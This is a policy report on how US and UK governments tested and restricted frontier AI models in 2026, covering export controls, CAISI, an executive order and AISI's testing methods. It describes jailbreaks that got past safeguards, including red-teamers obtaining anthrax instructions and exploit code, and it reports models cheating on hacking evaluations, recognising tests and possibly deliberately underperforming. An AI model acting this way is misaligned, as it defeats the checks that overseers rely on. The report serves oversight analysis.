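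US officials did have some warning. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total helping to attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Nobody found one, though AISI made some progress towards one.

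Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was a Glasswing partner, then found a narrower way past the filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an order to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

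The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence for a particular item. It also applied to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

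Export controls were a poor fit for this danger because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 available to every American without fixing the gap in the model's filters.

Anthropic says the letter did not explain the national security concern and that officials described their evidence only verbally. The company then tried the same tasks on other models. It reports that many weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If so, the order denied foreigners something they could easily get elsewhere, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

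This was fire-alarm oversight. The alarm reached officials within days, but there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring four things:

- how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could discover it.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these. Officials with such a scale might have asked for a fix and left the model running.

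The fix took about two weeks. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models in a letter dated 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its foreign partners. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable future models, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

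### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. Two White House offices asked it to offer the model only to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The US government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its release. Officials had already been able to preview the model, and Axios' source said they stepped in because it had "Mythos-like" capability.

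OpenAI's own assessment was milder. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was below the "critical" level in the company's safety framework. In tests on two web browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release the model to everyone on 9 July. The restriction may have delayed the release only slightly, because OpenAI was already planning two more weeks of its own tests before the launch.

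Accounts differ on whether the government approved the release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a "green light", but a White House official replied that companies need no permission, since President Trump's executive order of 2 June bars compulsory licensing of releases. Tom's Hardware, however, cited sources who said Lutnick had called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without the agencies' approval. The official may well be right about the law, but Altman had good reason to treat the warning as more than a suggestion, because Lutnick's department had just forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw its best product.

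### Who knew, and when

| Group | Learned of Mythos Preview | Could use or test it | Could use or test Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | During training | From 24 February | Before 9 June | Anthropic |
| Outside evaluators | Before 7 April | Before 7 April (METR, Epoch AI) | Before 9 June (METR and others) | Anthropic |
| Partner companies | Many by March | Many from March; about 50 organisations in April, 200 in June | Mythos 5 from 9 June; cut off on 12 June; some US partners back after 26 June | Anthropic |
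| US officials | By 7 April | Probably before 7 April, as Anthropic mentions government testers | Before 9 June | Anthropic |
| Allied governments | Britain by April; others apparently with the public | AISI tested it; others were seeking access in mid-May | AISI before 9 June | Axios |
| The public | 7 April, apart from a possible leak in March | Never | Fable 5 from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July | Anthropic |

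US officials had known of the model for at least nine weeks when the Commerce Department sent its order, and government testers had already worked on Fable 5's safeguards. The government also acted quickly, forcing a product off the market three days after launch. But it had no rule for deciding when to step in and no legal tool designed for the purpose. In June it treated two models that it considered comparable quite differently, sending Anthropic a binding order after release and making a request to OpenAI before release. The executive order was only ten days old on 12 June, however, and the voluntary testing scheme it called for was still being set up.

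Officials also had to act before anyone knew how large the advance was. Epoch AI published its review nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, two days after the model's successor went on sale and one day before the export controls. The review could hardly have come out much sooner, because it drew on harder tests that did not exist in April and on flaws that take time to appear in public records.

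This was the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, and waiting for more evidence would have left less time to prepare. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. By the end of June, the administration thought OpenAI had one.

For some decisions, the size of the advance hardly mattered. A hospital should speed up its software repairs whether Mythos Preview was three months ahead of the trend or thirteen. The export controls depended on whether Fable 5's filters kept dangerous abilities away from the public, which Epoch AI's review didn't address. Running the Amazon researchers' tasks on older models would have helped, and Anthropic reported a first comparison of this kind on the day the order arrived. The government could probably have run one before sending the order.

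Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. Predictable rules would benefit the company and also help officials, who could then ask for evidence in a standard form and explain their decisions in public.

### If the model had been open-weight

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off, change its filters and switch it back on, so mistakes on both sides were fairly easy to correct. If the order was an overreaction, customers lost access to the model needlessly, but for less than three weeks.

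If a developer had instead published the parameters of an equally capable model on 9 June, people in many countries would have had copies by 12 June that no export order could retrieve. New filters would not have helped, because anyone running a copy can leave them out. Anthropic keeps 30 days of records for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to spot attacks, but nobody would be keeping such records for private copies. Defenders would not have had a two-month head start like the one Glasswing gave them, because attackers would have got the model on the same day.

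An open-weight release would probably have helped attackers more than defenders, at least at first, because Glasswing's partners, which included some of the world's largest software companies, were already finding flaws faster than people could repair them. It would also have had some advantages. Sceptics could have tested the model themselves, which might have shortened the dispute over its abilities, and small hospitals and volunteer programmers would have had the same tool as Microsoft.

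Governments' best chance to intervene would have been in the six weeks before Mythos Preview was published, between 24 February and 7 April, but most apparently did not know then that the model existed. If officials had known, the US government might have tried to use export law against an American company, as it did in June. It would have had much less power over a developer in another country.

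## The US testing centre CAISI and the 2026 executive order

A developer that wants to show the US government a model before release usually takes it to CAISI, a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI has the access and technical staff to test models. It has never had power over developers, and in June 2026 it also lost its ability to speak publicly. An executive order that month gave the main decision about new models to the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service.

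### What CAISI does

The Commerce Department created the office in November 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. She left in February 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The office still continued to test models after the renaming.

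On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the government had renegotiated the two older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Under the terms described in NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary, and specialists from other agencies can take part. Developers often supply a version with reduced safeguards or none, so the testers can measure the model itself, which an ordinary customer testing Claude Fable 5.2 can't do. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

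The office has also studied Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, and in March it agreed to help federal agencies assess the AI tools they use, according to Smith (2026), in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*.

CAISI has very little money for this work. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its funding for the year at about $15 million: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI released 15 models between September and November. At that rate, CAISI would have about $250,000 per model if it spent its entire budget on testing them. The British institute's budget is several times as large as CAISI's.

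Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington and mentions Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning language models at OpenAI. But no law requires developers to submit models or fix what the testers find, and other parts of the government can also ignore CAISI. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls, and its results apparently had little influence on the decision.

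### Lost directors and a halt to publication

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. If a past job at a developer disqualifies people, CAISI will struggle to find a director who knows frontier models well, because so many people with that knowledge have worked for a developer.

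His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. An official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, who had taken over NIST weeks before, became CAISI's acting director. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but CAISI still had none in November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

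The announcement of the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements stayed on the Commerce Department's website for less than a week. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that on 11 May the link led to an error page and later to CAISI's own site. The department gave no reason, but a Wall Street Journal story in June, carried by the Hindustan Times, said White House officials had wanted the notice gone while they finished the executive order.

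The same story, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, also reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI could still test models and brief other agencies. The halt could have been brief, since the order's main deadline was 1 August. But in August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November AP found that they had not resumed.

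This matters more for CAISI than it would for a regulator, which can make a company act on a report even if nobody else reads it. CAISI can't make companies act, so much of its influence depended on customers, journalists and legislators reading its findings.

By November the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will now soften or suppress findings. Others think the closer tie could bring the center attention and money. Both could be right, but outsiders could not detect softened findings while the reports are secret.

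### Executive Order 14409

President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with AI executives invited to watch, but called off the signing hours beforehand. David Sacks, a technology investor who had been the White House's AI czar until March, had reportedly objected. Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, and the final text gives it up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

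The order's defence provisions direct agencies to secure federal computer systems quickly and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. They also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where government and industry share newly found software flaws and distribute the fixes. Testers who found that a model is dangerous in the hands of hackers would therefore have a place to report it.

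The rules on new models are in section 3 of the text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. They work like this:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA lead the design of a classified set of tests for hacking ability and of a threshold score.
2. A developer that is building a model can ask the government whether it reaches the threshold.
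3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting several other officials. A model that qualifies becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running important infrastructure can prepare their defences.

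The 30 days in step 4 count back from when trusted partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does, though press reports often describe the step as 30 days before release. Many of Anthropic's partners had Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. Under the order, the government's 30 days would have started in February, early enough to plan for the model and at about the time Anthropic's engineers began using it. The text doesn't cover a model that goes to the public without going to trusted partners first.

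The order has two large gaps. Every step is voluntary, so a developer can skip the whole procedure, and the tests cover only hacking. A model that could guide a novice through making a virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CAISI's remit includes biological weapons, but the order does not mention CAISI and gives the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only a right to be consulted. Some officials complained that the order had handed CAISI's work to a new group, according to the Wall Street Journal story, though Transformer mentions reports that CAISI will still play a "crucial" part.

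Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licensing requirement. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents this as a protection for developers, but it limits only what that section authorises. A later clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, so the Commerce Department could impose export controls on Anthropic ten days afterwards without breaking the order. Under another clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

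Reactions were mixed even among supporters of testing. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the NSA's role but said he would watch for attempts to use the scheme to pressure companies politically. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, was glad that the order avoided mandatory licensing but also worried about political punishment. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought companies still had reason to fear that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

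### How many reviews at once

Thirty days sounds short, but developers now release models so often that the reviews would overlap. Little's law, a basic result in the mathematics of queues, shows by how much. Over a long period, the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one stays. A shop that gets 60 customers an hour, each staying for ten minutes, has ten customers inside on average. For model testing:

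reviews under way = models arriving per day × days per review

Google released four Gemini 4 models in the seven weeks from 30 September to 18 November 2026. If each review takes 30 days, this one developer would have an average of about 1.8 models under review at once, based on the three gaps between releases (3/49 × 30). Counting all four releases instead gives about 2.4, which is slightly high because the period begins and ends with a release.

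The table applies the formula to other cases. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 count as one model, and every review is assumed to take the full time allowed.

| Models reviewed | Number | Period | Days per review | Average reviews at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 4 | 49 days | 30 | 2.4 |
| The same, under the May draft | 4 | 49 days | 90 | 7.3 |
| The same, with the 14 days some in industry wanted | 4 | 49 days | 14 | 1.1 |
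| All models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, September to November | 15 | 91 days | 30 | 4.9 |
| Only those with a large jump in hacking ability (a guess) | 3 | 91 days | 30 | 1.0 |

Five reviews at once would be a heavy load for an office of CAISI's size. It did about 40 evaluations in the two and a half years to May, or between one and two a month, while the four developers were releasing five models a month in the autumn. The NSA has far more money and staff, but it also has plenty of other work for people who understand both hacking and AI.

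Averages also understate the workload in the busiest weeks. These four developers released seven models between 21 and 30 September. Thirty-day reviews of all seven would have overlapped for the first three weeks of September. One of the seven, GPT-6.1 Sol, replaced another after a week, so the testers would have been reviewing two versions of nearly the same product for most of the month.

Sacks reads the order narrowly, which would eliminate most of this work. He wrote that people in the discussions he took part in agreed that it would apply only to "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities (eg Mythos)" and not to incremental versions of existing models. He called the cut to 30 days "a game changer", because developers could comply without delaying their releases.

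Perhaps three of the autumn's 15 models would count, the ones with restricted releases (GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Mythos 5.2). Even a small office could review three models in 91 days, one at a time. Sacks might also exclude Mythos 5.2, since its name marks it as an incremental version.

On his reading, someone has to identify the step-changes, and names and version numbers aren't enough to do that. Testers could briefly check every model instead. By Little's law, spending two days on each of the 15 models would add only 0.3 to the average number under test at any time. The harder problem is that the order relies on developers to come forward, so a company that underestimated its own model, or preferred not to know what it could do, could avoid testing altogether.

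The order's text also differs slightly from Sacks's description. It calls for a threshold, which is a fixed level of ability, whereas a step-change is a difference between one model and the next. The two criteria lead to similar results for the first model to cross the threshold. After that they diverge, because competitors catch up and soon every new frontier model is above the threshold, however small its advance. In June officials already thought GPT-5.6 was "Mythos-like", less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. With a fixed threshold, the number of simultaneous reviews would climb towards five. The agencies could raise the threshold periodically, but then models as capable as those that caused alarm in spring would escape review by winter. Since the threshold is classified, outsiders can't tell which approach the NSA has taken.

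### The unpublished framework

The order also called for a framework, a document explaining how developers and the government would work together. The White House said on 3 August that it had met the deadline, but did not say what the framework contained or who had seen it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the tests and the threshold, but many observers had expected to be able to read the rest. A White House official said that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

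The next day officials went through the framework with invited companies, and three people familiar with the discussions said there were no plans to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nobody would say whether allied governments could become trusted partners.

The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even reveal that one had taken place. The public knows that GPT-6 Astra went through the process because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say so, calling the process "productive".

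On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month. The administration still declined to produce key documents later in the autumn, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

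### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By then the White House had also taken a different approach. On 29 September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump signed a one-page accord with SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. He called it "self-policing". Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six.

*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four layers of control that the signatories promised. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, a team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from the team and the auditor. The accord covers more than the executive order, since it isn't limited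 to hacking and also applies during training. But it is voluntary, and it suggests only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. He had ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is also why CAISI has a new name. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other senior officials, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, lead it. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), they answer directly to Trump and his chief of staff and must deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

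For two months the accord had no timetable. On 3 December, members of the force met the six companies and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, so that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways |
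| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Four weeks from meeting to first deadline is quick for a government. But the order of the steps is odd, because the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards they will presumably check. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together released at least seven models between the signing and the December meeting.

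None of these steps requires a company to show an audit to the government or the public. In November AP reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord, and the new dates only set deadlines for the companies. CAISI would be the obvious body to read the audits and compare them with its own tests. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing has left if companies are encouraged to test themselves or hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can replace an evaluator it hires or limit what that evaluator sees. The company doesn't pay a government tester, but that tester is only somewhat better placed because its access is voluntary.

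### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Some secrecy is necessary. A published set of hacking tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on it, making the scores a poor measure of ability. Companies also won't hand over unreleased models, especially with the safeguards removed, unless the government can keep their trade secrets.

These reasons apply to the test questions and the models, but hardly to the framework, which sets out a procedure. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) made this distinction in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary carried by Homeland Security Newswire. It accepted that details useful to attackers should stay classified, but saw no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. The case for publishing the threshold is less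 clear-cut than Cato suggests, because a developer that knew the exact score could aim just below it. Publishing a general description of the abilities that count would avoid this problem.

Developers outside the process have the most immediate complaint. Semafor pointed out in *White house silent on public release of its AI framework* that companies that weren't briefed have to decide whether to join a scheme they haven't read. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller laboratories suspect Washington is giving their larger rivals a head start. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview also largely left out open-source developers. This is unfortunate because review before release is most valuable for models that can't be recalled afterwards.

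Congress has to decide how much money CAISI should get and whether to give it legal powers, and it now has to do so without seeing the office's recent work. Researchers can't look for mistakes in tests they know nothing about. The federal road safety agency publishes its crash test results, so buyers can choose a safer car and manufacturers have a reason to build one. A secret review of an AI model gives customers no such information. The secrecy also makes Warner's worry about political pressure impossible to settle, because the public record would look the same whether the government cleared a dangerous model as a favour, held up a safe one out of spite, or did its job well.

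In October Mingyan Liu offered a partial remedy in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She mainly objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside could catch an error. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the evaluations, while the agencies keep the final say. These centres have secure buildings and staff with experience in both AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from developers. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for who can be a trusted partner.

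The research centres could probably find technical mistakes without leaking classified material. They are less independent of the government than of the companies, because they depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Liu concedes that adding another assessor takes time, and the review lasts only 30 days. The centres could avoid most of the delay by checking the tests and the threshold in advance and then reviewing only a few individual decisions.

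Her plan would do less for anyone without a security clearance. Published criteria for trusted partners would help hospitals and utilities that want early access, but customers would still not know whether a model had been reviewed. At almost no risk, the government could list the models it has reviewed, the dates and the broad kinds of danger it tested for. CAISI could go further and resume publishing summaries, with the sensitive parts removed. It published assessments before June, so the administration would only have to withdraw an instruction.

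## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does much the same work as CAISI, but it has several times as much money and still publishes many of its results. Like CAISI, it has no legal power over developers. Most leading developers are American, so AISI depends on the goodwill of foreign companies and, as became clear in September 2026, of the White House.

### Money and staff

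Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2023, when he was prime minister. He recalls in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that the pace of development had surprised even them. That summer the government formed a small research team, which became the AI Safety Institute in November. Its remit ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In February 2025 a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to security. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks the institute should study, and rules out bias and freedom of speech.

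The institute hired 23 researchers in the months around its launch and had a technical team of more than 30 by May 2024, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. Two years later it had about 100 employees, who came from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below senior leadership earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave.

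People who move between developers and government bring conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The sale removed the financial conflict and let AISI keep his expertise, whereas CAISI lost Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days.

AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million (roughly $88 million), according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In July, Transformer estimated that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding, which fits this budget, and more than three times its staff. In October the government promised another £120 million to test new systems and develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

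AISI's funding seems to make a difference. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found, though CAISI may have reported some of its findings privately.

### Links to the rest of government

AISI has mostly avoided the problem Whittlestone and Clark foresaw, in which no department can use the test results. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British businesses on security, so its findings about hacking can inform that advice. It also does joint research with the Home Office on crime and with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Adam Beaumont, its interim director until 2026, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency.

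Some of these links depended on Jade Leung, who was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. At the end of September 2026 she left both jobs for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair. The government had not yet chosen a new adviser when the Cabinet Office announced the change in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

AISI's advice can still reach the prime minister quickly. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited a letter from the institute when he told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. In the letter, AISI said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham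 also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

### How a test runs

A pre-release test begins when a developer agrees to let AISI use a model. The developer doesn't tell the institute how the model was trained. AISI examines what the model can do and how well its safeguards stop people from misusing it.

For hacking, the testers start with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. The challenges range from beginner to expert level, and the model tries each one several times because its results vary. The hardest tests are cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In one range, "The Last Ones", the model must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

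Computing power limits what the tests can show. A model works through a problem by producing tokens, which are fragments of words, and every token costs money. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a range. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so its score understates what an attacker willing to use more tokens could get from it. AISI has released a free tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough, which leaves more computing power for tests whose results are still uncertain.

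Scores can also be too high when models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, so testers have to examine how a model reached its answer.

Other staff, known as a red team, attack the safeguards. In May, The Indian Express described four of them trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot that at first refused. They used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

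AISI reports its findings to the developer, which tries to fix any problems and tells AISI what it has done. Some results go only to the companies and certain government agencies. AISI publishes others, but outsiders can't tell how many models it has missed. When asked in Parliament which companies had given AISI early access, Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on the subject, for commercial and security reasons (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

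The length of a test depends on how long the developer will wait. AISI and others had several weeks to attack Claude Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. But in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026), some testers said they were getting far less time before releases than they used to.

AISI had studied more than 30 systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That is a little over one a month, while Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together released about five a month in the autumn of 2026. Even with its larger budget, AISI probably has to choose which models to test. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that its relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

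### Two versions of Mythos Preview

AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test Claude Mythos Preview before its announcement on 7 April 2026, and it published its results six days later. The model solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

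It failed on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on the computers that control industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to cross first, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack the industrial ones.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could plausibly explain the improvement from three to six on "The Last Ones". The "Cooling Tower" result is stronger evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before.

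Both versions had the same name, and Anthropic did not release the newer one as a separate model. An agency that tested each model only once, at release, would have missed the change. AISI found it only because Anthropic gave the institute access again.

The ranges are easier than most real targets because nobody defends them, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

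### How quickly a finding goes out of date

AISI also measures how fast models are improving at hacking. It estimates how long each task in a set would take a human expert, then works out the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was a 16-minute task.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. If the trend holds, the length of task that the best models can manage grows like this:

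length after *t* months = length today × 2^(*t* / doubling time)

The table shows how far the best models would have moved on since a test.

| Age of the finding | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times as long | 1.2 times as long |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |

If a government relied on annual reviews, models would be doing tasks about three times as long by the next review on the older estimate, and almost six times as long on the newer one.

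The estimate of 4.7 months was already out of date when AISI published it in May. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both performed well above the trend, and AISI could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The measurement is rough. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set can no longer measure how good the best models are. AISI also allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over the years. But the trend holds when any single model is left out, with estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's figures for software tasks imply a similar 4.2 months.

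Findings about what a model can do stay useful much longer than findings about what it can't. Mythos Preview's ability to take over a weakly defended network is as good a reason for a hospital to repair its software today as it was in April, but AISI's finding that the model could not complete "Cooling Tower" held for about a month. Governments need to know what a model can't do in order to judge whether its release is safe.

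AISI's tests of closed models also help defenders estimate how long they have to prepare. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. When AISI finds a dangerous hacking skill in a new closed model, defenders may have half a year or less before anyone can download a model with the same skill.

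### Models that suspect a test

AISI also runs alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has a chance to do otherwise. In one, testers asked Claude models to do research on making future AI systems safer and checked whether the models would sabotage the work. AISI says a key problem is that models can recognise such tests and change their behaviour.

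It has become common for AI models to consider that they might be in an evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model may suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion, and if it is just as suspicious during ordinary work, it might behave the same way there. But good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model may have behaved well because it was being tested. Hacking scores are less affected, since a model can't finish a 32-step attack that is beyond its abilities. It could still deliberately do badly, so a low score is less reassuring than it used to be.

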